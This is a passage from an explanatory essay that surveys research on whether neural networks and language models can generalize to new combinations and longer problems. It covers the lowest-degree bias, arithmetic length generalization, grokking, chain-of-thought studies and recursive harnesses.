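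M = n × (number of training examples needed for the hardest of these functions)

A smaller M means better alignment. A fully connected network can also represent Bellman-Ford, but it has to learn the whole loop instead of a single update. They proved that better alignment reduces the number of examples needed, under the simplifying assumption that each part trains separately on correct intermediate answers.

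That result covers new cases from the training distribution. For extrapolation, the 2020 paper adds the stricter condition that the functions be linear. It offers this as a hypothesis and proves it only for a simpler problem, finding the largest number of neighbours of any point. Experiments support it for shortest paths and for predicting how objects move under gravity. In the gravity task, the researchers calculated each object's pull on the others and gave the network those values. These values added no information beyond the masses and positions, but the network extrapolated better because the remaining step was linear.

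Nerem, Chen and colleagues (2025) proved part of this in *Graph neural networks extrapolate out-of-distribution for shortest paths*. They added a penalty for every nonzero weight, and showed that if a minimum-taking graph network comes close enough to the lowest possible loss on a few small maps, it carries out Bellman-Ford almost exactly on a map of any size. In their simplest example, which has five adjustable numbers, eight maps of one or two roads are enough. The guarantee covers a fixed number of rounds, so routes with more roads need more rounds. They didn't prove that training will reach such a low loss, although training did reach it in their experiments with a similar penalty. The network extrapolates because its designers knew the algorithm and supplied the minimum, the penalty and a carefully chosen training set.

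### The lowest-degree bias

Logical inputs are either true or false, so they have no values "further out". Abbe and colleagues found a different bias for such inputs. They code each input as 1 or −1 and write the target as a sum of products of inputs. The degree of a product is the number of inputs in it.

Take the target x₁·x₂, and suppose x₂ is always 1 during training:

| x₁ | x₂ | In training? | Correct answer, x₁·x₂ | Answer from "x₁" |
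|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | yes | 1 | 1 |
| −1 | 1 | yes | −1 | −1 |
| 1 | −1 | no | −1 | 1 |
| −1 | −1 | no | 1 | −1 |

The function x₁·x₂ + (1 − x₂)·Δ fits the training data for any Δ, because 1 − x₂ is zero there. Setting Δ to x₁ gives the function x₁, which has degree 1 instead of 2. A network with the lowest-degree bias learns this function, so it gets every case with x₂ = −1 wrong.

The theorem that covers this example is about random-features models, in which the first layer keeps its random starting weights and training changes only the output weights. It has several conditions:

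- The answer depends on a fixed number of inputs, while the total number of inputs, d, grows without limit. The example therefore needs many irrelevant inputs besides x₁ and x₂.
- The number of hidden units also grows without limit.
- Training uses every case outside the held-out region and fits them all exactly, starting with output weights of zero and minimising squared error.
- The hidden units respond to products of every relevant degree, but more weakly to longer products.

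Under these conditions, the model's answers approach those of the lowest-degree function that fits the training data. Gradient descent from zero reaches the exact fit with the smallest weights, and lower-degree functions need smaller weights. A random hidden unit responds only weakly to a product of several inputs, so the output weights must be large to represent that product. With d inputs, learning a product of k of them requires squared weights that add up to roughly dᵏ. For d = 100, that is about 100 for x₁ and 10,000 for x₁·x₂, ignoring constants.

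The last condition excludes some common designs. Units that square their input don't favour single inputs over products of two, and ReLUs have only a weaker form of the bias. Abbe and colleagues also proved results for linear networks, but only for linear targets, which don't include x₁·x₂.

They tested transformers by experiment instead. One target was again the product of two of the 15 inputs, but this time training left out only the cases where both were −1. The transformer learned a function very close to x₁ + x₂ − 1, which is correct for the three combinations in training. For the missing combination, this formula gives −1 − 1 − 1 = −3, but the right answer is 1. The tile-price formula discussed earlier gives the same result. For prices that are additive, the lowest-degree bias would give the right answer.

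These transformers process all their inputs at once, whereas most language models process text from left to right. The bias can fade in left-to-right transformers, and very large learning rates can also weaken it, so it isn't a general law of neural networks.

The same bias helps explain why networks have trouble with longer problems. Parity, the odd-or-even problem described earlier, becomes the product of all the inputs when each 1 is coded as −1. If there are three inputs and training includes only strings with at most one −1, the lowest-degree function that fits is x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2. For a string with two −1s, it gives −3 instead of 1. Abbe and colleagues proved a general bound for a target that is the product of k inputs, when training includes only strings with at most r negative inputs and r is less than k. The average squared error of the lowest-degree function exceeds the square of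 the number of ways to choose r items from k − 1. For k = 15 and r = 10, this bound is about a million.

Not every such error should count as a failure to reason, since a sensible person would also ignore x₂ if it never changed. Marcus's copying task is different because people applied the copying rule to the unfamiliar digit and the network did not.

### Adding longer numbers

Parity is an artificial task, but addition raises a similar problem. Transformers trained on whole sums usually can't add numbers longer than those in training. *Recurrent Looped Transformer* (2026) reports tests of six designs. All six reached 100% accuracy on numbers of one to eight digits but were less accurate on longer ones, even though the test supplied the correct earlier digits of each answer.

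Part of the difficulty is working out which digits belong together. A transformer compares all the symbols in its input and usually gets their order from a position encoding, a set of numbers that marks where each symbol is. In an ordinary encoding, the units digits of two numbers have different positions, and the distance between them changes with the length of the numbers. People avoid this problem by writing one number under the other.

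McLeish, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings*, marked each digit with its place within its own number, so that digits in the same column received the same mark. They called these marks Abacus embeddings. They also wrote all numbers backwards, units first, so that the network could work in the order of the carries. After training on numbers of up to 20 digits, their best models got every digit right in up to 99% of 100-digit sums.

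The counting started from a random value between 1 and 100 in each training batch, so the network trained on marks for high positions even though it had never seen a long number. It was extrapolating to longer problems but not to new position marks. McLeish and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't handle marks that never occurred in training.

In *Position Coupling* (2024), Cho, Cha and colleagues independently developed a similar method that also gives each digit of the answer the same mark as its column. After training on 30-digit sums, a network with a single layer added 200-digit numbers with more than 95% accuracy. Networks trained on sums of up to 10 digits reached 70 digits, and those trained on up to 20 reached 135. The researchers also proved that a one-layer transformer with these marks can represent addition for extremely long numbers, but one without any position information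 can't represent it fully.

A six-layer network did slightly worse than the smaller ones. Cho and colleagues suspect it had enough capacity to learn a shortcut that worked only for the lengths seen in training. If so, a bigger network can extrapolate worse because it has more ways to fit the same data.

The common position encodings don't suit this task. RoPE, the usual choice in language models, rotates a symbol's vector by an angle that depends on the symbol's position. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that longer numbers require rotations that never occurred in training. ALiBi favours nearby symbols, which makes it harder to pass a carry along a long number.

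Nevermann and Gros (2026), in *Distance generalization in transformers*, tested distance separately from length. They kept the input at 256 symbols and trained transformers to copy earlier symbols after a delay of 15 to 25 symbols. On other delays, transformers with RoPE position encoding did worst, and a transformer with no position encoding did best. It can still infer some order because each symbol can only draw on earlier ones. The results show that a position encoding can hinder extrapolation even when the input is no longer than in training.

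Two later methods don't rely on position encoding. In *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025) trained an ordinary transformer without position encoding on sums of up to 16 digits. They then had it answer sums one digit longer, added its answers to the training data and trained it again. By repeating this, they reached nearly perfect accuracy at 100 digits, although the network extrapolated only a little in each round. For harder tasks such as multiplication, errors built up unless the researchers filtered the answers, for example by majority vote.

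*Differentiable Exact Learning* (Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion, 2026) reports the most extreme result. The paper describes a small network trained to move around a grid, reading and writing one symbol at a time. The training data recorded every symbol an expert program read and wrote, and every move it made, but not the program's internal state. After training on 250 recordings of decimal sums with at most three digits, the network added 5,000-digit numbers.

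| Work | Longest numbers in training | Length reached | What people supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| McLeish and colleagues | 20 digits | 100 digits | A mark for each digit's column |
| Cho and colleagues | 30 digits | 200 digits, the limit of the test | The same mark for matching digits |
| Lee and colleagues | 16 digits | 100 digits | A schedule of gradually longer sums |
| Papazov and colleagues | 3 digits | 5,000 digits, the limit of the test | A record of every step |

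A 5,000-digit sum as a whole is far outside the training data, but each step combines a symbol and an internal state that also occur in short sums. This is the column-by-column factorisation described earlier, which the network learned from the recordings. For the arithmetic tasks, the researchers also extracted a simple table of rules from their trained networks and proved that the rules give correct sums and products at any length.

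Such proofs matter because random tests can miss rare errors. A carry passes through a column only if the two digits add up to 9, which happens in one random column in ten, so a carry very rarely runs through ten columns. Papazov and colleagues describe an earlier network, the Neural GPU, that handled random binary numbers 100 times longer than those in training but failed on long carries. So they also tested their own networks on numbers made of one repeated digit.

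Adding more examples of the same length may be a poor way to improve extrapolation. Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026), in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, showed that making the training strings longer can be exponentially more efficient than adding more of them. This is a problem for the idea that dense sampling matters most, because the kind of example may matter more than the number.

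### Smooth curves that are also algorithms

In most of these cases, people built part of the algorithm into the network or demonstrated it. Chollet could accept all of them and still say that a network without such help only fits a smooth curve. The best-known evidence against that claim comes from modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as hours do on a clock. With a modulus of 113, 100 + 20 equals 7.

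In 2022, Alethea Power and colleagues reported that small transformers trained on such tasks could first memorise their training examples and then, much later in training, begin to answer new ones correctly. They called this grokking. Neel Nanda and colleagues took one of these networks apart in 2023. It had trained on about 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, and nobody had told it how to add them. They found that it worked as follows:

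1. It places each number on several circles, at an angle of 2πk/113 times the number, and stores the sine and cosine of that angle. Each circle has its own whole number k.
2. It combines the sines and cosines of the two inputs, a and b, to get those of the summed angle, using identities such as cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β.
3. It gives each possible answer c a score, by adding up cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113) over the circles.

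The correct answer gets the highest possible score because every cosine equals 1, while the cosines for wrong answers partly cancel. The circles appeared in the weights at about the time the network started to answer new pairs correctly. Nanda and colleagues confirmed the circles' role by removing parts of the network.

Every step in this method is smooth, yet the answer with the highest score is exactly right. So the same network can both fit a smooth curve and learn an algorithm. The result also bears on the premise that reasoning problems lack helpful neighbours, because the network received each number as a separate symbol with no order and learned an arrangement in which the problem became one of adding angles.

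The result is narrower as evidence about extrapolation, because the test pairs were a random sample from the same set and every number had occurred in training. If each number has its own on-off input, the missing pairs lie outside the convex hull of the training pairs, but they are in-distribution and within the range of each input. The network could not have handled a symbol for a new number. One small network also does not refute Chollet's claim that most programs are out of reach, but it does show that gradient descent can find a program that nobody demonstrated.

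Some researchers who study the insides of networks propose the program-synthesis hypothesis, which says that deep learning in general searches for a simple program that explains the data, built from small parts that each handle a few inputs. The ideal version is Solomonoff induction, a theory from the 1960s in which a learner considers every program that fits the data and gives more weight to shorter ones. No computer can carry this out, but supporters of the hypothesis suggest that gradient descent achieves something similar in a different way.

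They also cite a 2020 study of an image classifier by Chris Olah and colleagues. It found that a car detector combines detectors from earlier in the network for wheels, windows and car bodies, in roughly the arrangement they have on a car. If that is typical, perception involves composition too, and differs less sharply from reasoning than the original argument suggests.

Supporters acknowledge that researchers have found complete, readable algorithms in only a few networks, mostly small ones, and that these could be exceptions. They also accept that no one has shown that training consistently favours simple programs, or explained how it would find them. Nor is it clear what counts as a program in a network whose weights vary continuously. But supporters argue that a network may contain a program that current tools can't read, just as someone who measured single transistors would struggle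 to recognise the game a computer is running. That is possible, but it means that failing to find a program can't count against the hypothesis.

The lowest-degree results are a better test of whether networks prefer short descriptions. For 15 inputs, parity is a single product, while a function of degree 6 or less can have up to 9,949 terms. A learner that preferred short descriptions would probably choose parity. When Abbe and colleagues trained an ordinary network on strings with fewer and fewer −1s, it relied less on the full product and more on low-degree terms. This network, at least, favored low degree over short descriptions. Even if training does favor simple programs, those programs may be wrong outside the data.

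### Using the relations between tasks

A recent approach tries to supply a more general bias than a particular algorithm. *Learning to Extrapolate to New Tasks* presents the Relational Task Extrapolator, which learns how to get from one task to another. Suppose a network has trained on cannon shots fired at speeds of 30 to 60 and must predict the path at 65. The extrapolator starts from the path at 60, which it knows, and applies a change of +5, which it has practised between other pairs of speeds:

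prediction for the new task = learned change applied to (input, known task, difference between the tasks)

The new speed is outside the training range, but the known task and the difference are both inside it, so only their combination is new. The method therefore replaces extrapolation beyond the training range with a composition problem, which is easier if the same change has the same effect everywhere.

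On quadratic functions with unfamiliar parameters, the new method cut the average squared error from about 120,000 to 733. The improvement on exponential functions was much smaller, from 1.25 to 0.80. In a parity task, language models were trained on hidden sets of two to five relevant inputs and tested on sets of six. Ordinary fine-tuning scored 52.9%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, and the new method scored 66.1%. When the researchers specified which known task to start from, it scored 100%.

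A test with text showed a similar gap. Models had to work out which two known operations, such as removing vowels or reversing a word, produced a set of examples, and then apply both to a new word. The method scored 45.3%, compared with 30.2% for a model that wrote out its reasoning and took a majority vote over 16 attempts. The method scored 76% when it was given the correct operations, so much of the remaining difficulty was in finding them.

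For discrete tasks, the method also needs training data that include how the tasks are related, and it can't extrapolate to a task that requires an entirely new kind of change. Its success supports the view that extrapolation depends on shared structure, but people still have to specify much of that structure.

### The task or the match

How well a network does on a given reasoning task depends on its design, so reasoning itself is not the obstacle. For example, merging by minimum instead of by sum changes the result for shortest paths, and new position marks change it for addition.

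The 2019 study by Xu and colleagues tested this more systematically. They adjusted every network until it fit its training data perfectly, then compared scores on new cases from the same distribution:

- A fully connected network failed to find the largest difference in value among a set of objects. Networks that process each object separately and add up the results succeeded.
- Those networks failed when the question was about the two objects furthest apart, because they never compare objects in pairs. Graph networks do, and they succeeded.
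- On a problem that requires finding the cheapest path, only graph networks with enough rounds succeeded.
- When the task was to say whether some of a set of numbers add up to zero, graph networks failed too. A network designed around exhaustive search succeeded.

All four are reasoning tasks, and the match between the network and the algorithm predicted the results better than the type of task did. Together with ReLU networks' failure to extrapolate x², this is strong evidence that "perception" and "reasoning" are the wrong categories for predicting what a particular network will do.

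The type of task is still a useful rough guide, because the biases of standard networks suit some tasks better than others. A convolutional network's reuse of weights across an image helps with almost any photograph, whereas a built-in minimum operation helps with shortest paths and marking each digit's column helps with arithmetic. People who want a network to reason outside its training data have usually had to find the right bias for each problem.

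As with dense sampling and factorisation, anyone can claim a match after a network succeeds. Researchers can avoid this when they know the algorithm, because they can estimate the number M before training. Nobody can write down the algorithm for a question in ordinary language, so researchers have no comparable measure there.

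## Can language models handle new combinations and longer chains of steps?

Language models learn to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. To control which combinations and lengths are new to a model, researchers either train a small model from scratch, as in the tests described earlier, or train an existing model further on invented problems.

Results up to mid-2025 were mostly poor, but several later ones are much better. Much of the difference comes from whether a model writes out its steps and how much training it has had in combining them.

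### Multiplication from familiar pieces

In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) tested the models of the time on multiplication, on logic puzzles about who lives in which house, and on choosing numbers from a list to get the largest sum without taking two neighbours. GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly only 59% of the time. That score is now out of date, but researchers still cite the paper for its explanation of such failures.

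Dziri and colleagues trained GPT-3 further on about 1.8 million multiplication problems, which covered most of the possible problems up to three digits by three, or four digits by two. The model was nearly perfect on new problems of the same sizes, but its accuracy fell sharply on larger ones. The same thing happened when they trained it to write out every step of long multiplication, and when they trained it for much longer, in a run that cost $50,000.

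To find out why, Dziri and colleagues treated each calculation as a network of intermediate results. For 7 × 49, the model has to work out 7 × 9 = 63, write 3 and carry 6, work out 7 × 4 = 28, add the carry to get 34, and join 34 and 3 to make 343. For each intermediate result, they counted how often the training data contained exactly the same calculation leading up to it. The counts were much higher for problems the model got right. They concluded that the models matched parts of a problem to parts that appeared in the training data, without learning the general procedure.

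Some of the models' written steps support this. In one test, a model multiplied four-digit numbers by two-digit numbers, a problem size missing from its training. Of its correct final answers, 82.3% came after steps that contained at least one error, so the model can't have reached those answers by following its own steps.

The counts are weaker evidence because they show only a correlation. A model that had learned the steps unevenly would also do best on the steps it had practised most. The larger problems also had longer numbers. The experiments on addition showed that common position encodings handle these badly even when each step is familiar. Dziri and colleagues also suggest that small errors build up over a long calculation, which would happen even if every step were familiar.

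### Two facts that a model can't put together

*Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (Wang, Yue and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which every question takes only two steps, so length plays no part. For example, a model that has learned that Barack's wife is Michelle and that Michelle was born in 1964 should be able to give the year Barack's wife was born. The model has to answer in a single pass, without generating any text first.

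Wang and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer, with roughly 57 million weights in its layers, on an invented world of 2,000 entities with 20 facts each. The training data included all 40,000 single facts and many two-step facts, but the two-step facts followed only from a chosen 95% of the single facts. The other 5% appeared only on their own.

After about 14,000 training steps, the model fitted its training data but could answer at most 9.2% of new two-step questions about the 95%. After about 50 times as much training, it answered nearly all of them, which is another case of grokking. But after two million training steps, it still answered none of the two-step questions about the other 5% correctly. Larger models and larger training sets of the same kind didn't help.

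Wang and colleagues worked out how the model reached its answers by swapping activations between questions and checking which swaps changed the answer. The lower layers look up the first fact, which gives "Michelle", and the upper layers look up the second, which gives "1964". Information in a transformer moves only upwards during a single pass, so the upper layers need their own copy of any fact used in the second step. Training pushes the model to store that copy only if the fact has already been used as a second step, and none of the facts in the 5% had been.

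The same kind of model succeeded at comparison, such as saying which of two people is older. Although 10% of the facts appeared only on their own in training, the model used them correctly in comparisons. It can look up both ages at once in the lower layers and compare them higher up, so it needs only one copy of each fact. Composition and comparison both require reasoning, and both tests held out facts in the same way, but the outcome depended on how well the task suited the network's design, as it did with shortest paths.

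If missing copies are the problem, making the layers share their weights should help, because every layer then has access to the same facts. Wang and colleagues found that it did improve the results. However, *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) reports that even after grokking, transformers with shared weights may not apply what they have learned to new facts as expected, so where the facts are stored is probably only part of the explanation.

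Another remedy is the simplest form of chain of thought, in which the model writes "Michelle" before it answers. The next pass then starts from the bottom layer with only one fact left to find, and the lower layers can look it up.

Chain of thought doesn't always help. In a harder comparison task, models had to find a connection between two entities among thousands of facts. Random guessing would score 33.3%. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 model, scored 28.7% when it answered directly and 11.3% when it wrote out its reasoning, mostly because it responded that the answer could not be decided. A small transformer trained on the same facts until it grokked them scored 99.3%.

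### The "mirage" experiments

*Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (Zhao, Tan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether writing out steps helps language models handle new combinations. The models, which had between 62,000 and 3 billion weights, applied two operations to short strings of letters. "Rotate" replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, wrapping from Z to A, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. "Shift" moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA. The models wrote the intermediate string before the answer.

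The steps and answers were right 100% of the time on combinations from training. The table shows the results for combinations that Zhao and colleagues had left out of training.

| Combinations in training | Combination in the test | Written steps right (%) | Final answer right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All except shift + shift | Shift + shift | 100 | 0.01 |
| All except rotate + rotate | Rotate + rotate | 100 | 0.01 |
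| Rotate, then shift | Shift, then rotate | 0 | 100 |
| Shift, then rotate | Rotate, then shift | 0 | 100 |

The answers in the last two rows are right because the order of these two operations doesn't matter. APPLE becomes CCYRN either way, so a model can apply the operations in the order it learned, rather than the order in the question, and still get the right answer.

After training on four-letter strings, the models also failed on strings of three or five letters, and tended to add or drop letters to get back to four. Zhao and colleagues further trained two existing models, with 8 and 14 billion weights, and found similar trends. They concluded that chain of thought is a "brittle mirage" outside the training distribution.

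This is good evidence about these models, but weak evidence about chain of thought in general. Two operations make only four two-step combinations. Training on three of them does little to favor a general rule for joining operations, because a model can learn each combination as a separate task. The models also recovered quickly when further training included the missing combination, even when it made up only about one example in 6,700. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the similarity between the new examples and the old ones, but a model that had learned nothing reusable about the two operations would probably need far more examples.

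The paper also offers a theorem in support of its view:

test loss ≤ training loss + 2BΔ + a term that shrinks as the training set grows

Here B is the largest possible loss, and Δ measures how different the test distribution is from the training distribution, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they have no cases in common. If none of the test combinations occurred in training, Δ = 1, and the theorem guarantees only that the loss is at most about 2B. Every model meets that bound, including one that answers perfectly, so the theorem is consistent with failure on new combinations but doesn't predict it.

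### Apple's puzzles

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple reported a similar breakdown in commercial models that write long chains of thought. They tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, among others, on four kinds of puzzle that they made steadily larger. One of the models had 32 billion weights, but Anthropic and OpenAI don't publish the sizes of theirs. The researchers also couldn't keep any examples out of the models' training data.

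One puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With n discs, the shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. Claude was nearly perfect with five discs, which need 31 moves, and almost always failed with eight, which need 255. On the smallest puzzles, models without long chains of thought did as well as models with them, or better. Long chains of thought helped on medium-sized puzzles, but every model scored zero on the largest. As the puzzles approached the size at which the models failed, the models began to write less, although they were well below their length limit.

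Two results were especially hard to explain. The models failed at about the same puzzle size even when the prompt gave them the solution procedure. Claude could also make about 100 correct moves in the ten-disc Tower of Hanoi, but only about four in a puzzle about ferrying three pairs of people across a river, which takes 11 moves to solve. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger versions of the river puzzle are rare on the web, so the models had probably seen few of them in training.

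Gary Marcus took the study as confirmation of his argument about training distributions. In the same Communications of the ACM article, he concedes that many people also make mistakes with eight discs, but replies that we build computers to be more reliable than people at this kind of task. That is a fair point about usefulness. But if people who understand the rule still fail with eight discs, the same failure in a model can't show that it hasn't learned the rule.

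*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) reports a preliminary test in which models wrote a short program to solve the Tower of Hanoi with 15 discs. They were highly accurate and used fewer than 5,000 tokens, whereas the full list of 32,767 moves would not fit within the 64,000-token limit that Shojaee and colleagues allowed. But that limit doesn't explain the failures with eight discs, because a list of 255 moves fits easily. Programs for the puzzle are also common on the web, so a model may be able to write one from memory.

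The same reply argues that the number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty, because each move in the Tower of Hanoi follows from a simple rule, while other puzzles require a search among many options. This might explain, without reference to training data, why the river puzzle was harder. Shojaee and colleagues had already considered this point, and argue that the search for an 11-move solution is still tiny compared with the search for a 255-move one. That comparison is relevant only if models search for the Hanoi solution, which they don't need to do if they can apply the rule.

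*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) points out that some of the river puzzles had no solution. Scoring models on those was a mistake, but the three-pair puzzle can be solved and Claude failed it anyway. The collapse was therefore real for these models. It is still unclear whether it happened because the larger puzzles were unfamiliar, since nobody outside the companies knows what was in the training data.

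### Practice at combining

Experiments that control the training data have had more encouraging results. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) summarises several of them. Florian Redhardt, Yassir Akram and Simon Schug found in 2025 that with more data and larger models, networks can learn to handle new combinations, provided that training covers enough of the possible combinations. This is close to the result that would count most against the strong claim, although the data grew along with the networks. A group led by Hoyeon Chang found that coverage alone is not always enough.

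Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, looked more closely at what kind of training is needed. They trained models with 100 million weights on arithmetic word problems. They distinguished depth, which is solving problems with more operations than those in training, from breadth, which is doing the same arithmetic in a new setting, for example with teachers in schools instead of animals in zoos. They counted a solution as correct only if every step and the answer were right.

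Training had up to three stages. In pre-training, the model learned to predict the next token in 10 billion tokens of worked problems. Mid-training continued in the same way on a narrower set of harder problems. In reinforcement learning, the model tried to solve problems itself and received a reward when it succeeded.

In the test of depth, the model was pre-trained on problems with two to ten operations. It could solve almost no problems with 15 to 20 operations, even with 128 attempts at each. After reinforcement learning on problems with 11 to 14 operations, the share it solved at least once in 128 attempts rose by up to 42%. The gains disappeared when the practice problems were too easy or too hard. On problems with ten operations or fewer, reinforcement learning made the model more likely to succeed on its first attempt, but didn't increase the number it could solve in 128 attempts.

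Whether the model could learn to solve longer problems in a new setting depended on its pre-training. In pre-training, it saw problems with up to 20 operations in a familiar setting, but only two-operation problems in the new one. Reinforcement learning then included problems of every length in both settings. The model learned to solve problems with up to 20 operations in the new setting when that setting made up 1% of pre-training, but failed to learn longer problems there when it made up 0.1% or less. Because the model practised on long problems in the new setting, this was not a strict held-out test. But it had never seen a worked solution to one, so it had to build the long chains itself.

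The model's correct solutions to the longer problems also tended to be structured differently from those in the familiar setting, which makes simple copying less likely. With the same amount of computing, mid-training followed by reinforcement learning did 10.8% better on the hardest problems than reinforcement learning alone.

These results suggest that reinforcement learning can join steps that a model already knows, but has little to work with if the steps are missing. He and colleagues asked whether knowing the steps is enough. They used models with 4, 7 and 8 billion weights and tasks from programming, such as keeping track of a list. For example, a model might start from [1, 2, 3] and have to carry out three operations, counting positions from 0:

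1. Insert 4 at position 2, which gives [1, 2, 4, 3].
2. Delete the item at position 0, which gives [2, 4, 3].
3. Insert 5 at position 1, which gives [2, 5, 4, 3].

One group of models trained on single operations and another on whole sequences, for the same number of training steps. Both trained on problems of length 5 to 10 and were tested on lengths up to 30. The models trained on sequences improved on sequences and usually on single operations too. Those trained on single operations improved on them but often improved little on sequences, especially sequences that mixed insertions and deletions. The difference was greatest in a task that splits into branches and then merges the results. Every model was nearly perfect on the single steps of this task, but the scores of models trained only on those steps soon fell to almost zero as the full task got longer.

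He and colleagues explain this with a bound on the chance of failure:

chance of failing the whole task ≤ C × average error on single steps

C is at least as large as the number of steps, and it grows if the situations that arise in the middle of a long task are rare in single-step training. Suppose a model gets 0.5% of single steps wrong. For a 20-step task with equally familiar situations, C is 20 and the chance of failure is at most 10%. If some of those situations are ten times rarer in training than in the task, C can reach 200 and the bound rises to 100%, so it no longer limits the chance of failure. So a step that looks familiar to a person may be unfamiliar to the model in the middle of a sequence.

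Practice with sequences improved the models only modestly when the test required skills that were absent from training, such as handling several dimensions.

### Turning one unfamiliar problem into several familiar ones

*Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (Liang, Yuan and Zhou, 2026) explains why writing out steps can help. Its simplest example is a model that has learned to translate from English to French and from French to German, but has never seen an English word paired with a German one. To answer at once, the model needs a direct link from English to German that its training never provided, but if it can write the French word first, it needs only the two translations it already knows.

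The same idea can extend to long chains. Suppose a model has trained on problems with three operations and now faces one with nine:

1. It reads the starting string and the list of nine operations, carries out the first one, and writes down the new string and the eight operations that remain.
2. It reads what it has just written and does the same again. It no longer needs the original string, because the new one contains the result of everything so far.
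3. After six rounds, it has a string and a list of three operations, which is the kind of problem it trained on.

Only the text that the network reads changes from round to round, and the written steps keep that text close to the training examples.

Liang and colleagues proved a bound for this process:

loss on the whole task ≤ constant × k × (loss on step 1 + … + loss on step T)

Here k is the number of tokens the model writes at each step and T is the number of steps. The terms on the right are losses on single steps, so the model can have a low loss on the whole task without having seen an example of it. The result assumes that each step is like those in training and that the written text contains everything needed for the next step. If the steps are unfamiliar, the bound gains an extra term for each one.

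They tested the idea on Qwen3-4B, an existing model with 4 billion weights, using five operations, such as reversing a string or substituting symbols, on strings made from six symbols. The training sets had about the same total number of steps. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Problems in training | 3 steps, written out | 9 steps, written out | 3 steps, answer only | 9 steps, answer only |
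|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 91.8 | 22.3 | 10.9 | 0.7 |
| 3 steps | 99.3 | 79.3 | 75.9 | 5.1 |
| 3 and 5 steps | 100 | 90.4 | 51.0 | 5.7 |

Among models trained on three-step problems, writing out the steps raised accuracy on nine-step problems from 5.1% to 79.3%. This result is hard to reconcile with the claim that chain of thought works only on familiar combinations. Zhao and colleagues may have got a different result because their models trained on at most three combinations, while five operations can make 125 different three-step sequences. Liang and colleagues also had the model write down which operations remained. In a related experiment, removing this information and the input to each step lowered average accuracy on seven-step problems from 85.4% to 67.6%.

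Even so, the steps were harder in a longer problem. The model solved 99.3% of three-step problems but only 79.3% of nine-step ones. If a nine-step problem were equivalent to three separate three-step problems, it would have solved about 98% (0.993 × 0.993 × 0.993). The first six rounds of a nine-step problem involve longer lists of operations than any in training, so the text isn't fully familiar until near the end.

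The first row of the table agrees with He and colleagues' finding that practice on single steps doesn't transfer well to long sequences. But a further experiment shows that a model doesn't need to practise every operation in a sequence. Liang and colleagues left one operation at a time out of all the multi-step training problems but kept it in the single-step ones, much as SCAN does with "jump". When the missing operation was "duplicate", the model solved 66.7% of nine-step problems by writing out its steps, compared with 3.4% when it gave only the answer. When the missing operation was "reverse", it solved 87.1% with written steps. The model seems to have learned from the other operations how to continue a sequence, and could then fit the missing one into it.

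### Programs that control what a model reads

A written chain of thought gets longer with every step, so the model's input can become unfamiliar even if the next step is easy. One solution is to shorten the input. Most AI agents now run inside a harness, a program that supplies the model's input, carries out its commands and can call other copies of the model. In *Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026) tested whether the right harness can help models generalize beyond their training.

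Their preferred design, the Recursive Language Model, keeps a long document outside the model's input. The model writes code that cuts the document into pieces, sends each piece to a fresh copy of the model, and combines the answers. For example, to count how many of several thousand questions ask about a place, the model can have copies label small batches and use code to add up the counts. If the document is eight times longer, the program makes more calls, but each copy still reads a short batch. They call such a task "locally in-distribution", because every call is familiar even though the whole task is new.

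Researchers trained a model with 30 billion weights on short versions of six tasks and tested it on versions 2 to 64 times longer. In the most extreme case, training inputs had at most 64,000 tokens and test inputs had up to 4 million. Without a harness, the model improved much more on the short tasks than on the long ones. With a recursive harness, its scores on the long tasks rose closely in line with its scores on the short ones.

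The harness also helped when the subject changed but the method stayed the same. For example, it helped a model trained to rank documents by writing style when the model then had to rank mathematical ones. Simpler harnesses did well when ordinary code could solve the task, but did poorly when the task required many separate judgements about meaning.

In another experiment, the researchers joined four tasks into one, with each task unlocking the next. A model with 27 billion weights, which had trained on the methods for solving such tasks one at a time, completed all four in 55.2% of cases, usually working through them in one growing record. After further training in handing the remaining tasks to a new copy of the system, which starts with an empty record, it completed all four in 77.5% of cases. Suggesting this approach in the prompt without the further training lowered the score from 55.2%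 to 47.2%, so the model had to practise dividing up the work before it could benefit.

### Refutation or restatement?

These results show that a problem isn't necessarily out of a model's reach just because it is far from the training data. A training set can cover the steps used in reasoning problems without densely covering the problems themselves, as column addition showed. A model that can write down its progress may therefore solve a problem very far from any training example using only familiar steps. This refutes an inference made by Chollet and others, who reasoned that networks will do badly on reasoning problems because no training set can cover them densely.

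Another part of the argument still holds. Each pass through the network is most reliable near its training data, and chain of thought helps because writing out the steps keeps each pass there. A defender could therefore say that reasoning is repeated interpolation. Like Chollet's current position, this is much weaker than the original claim. It also reduces the contrast with perception, since Bottou's page reader likewise answers a new question by joining parts that each deal with familiar cases.

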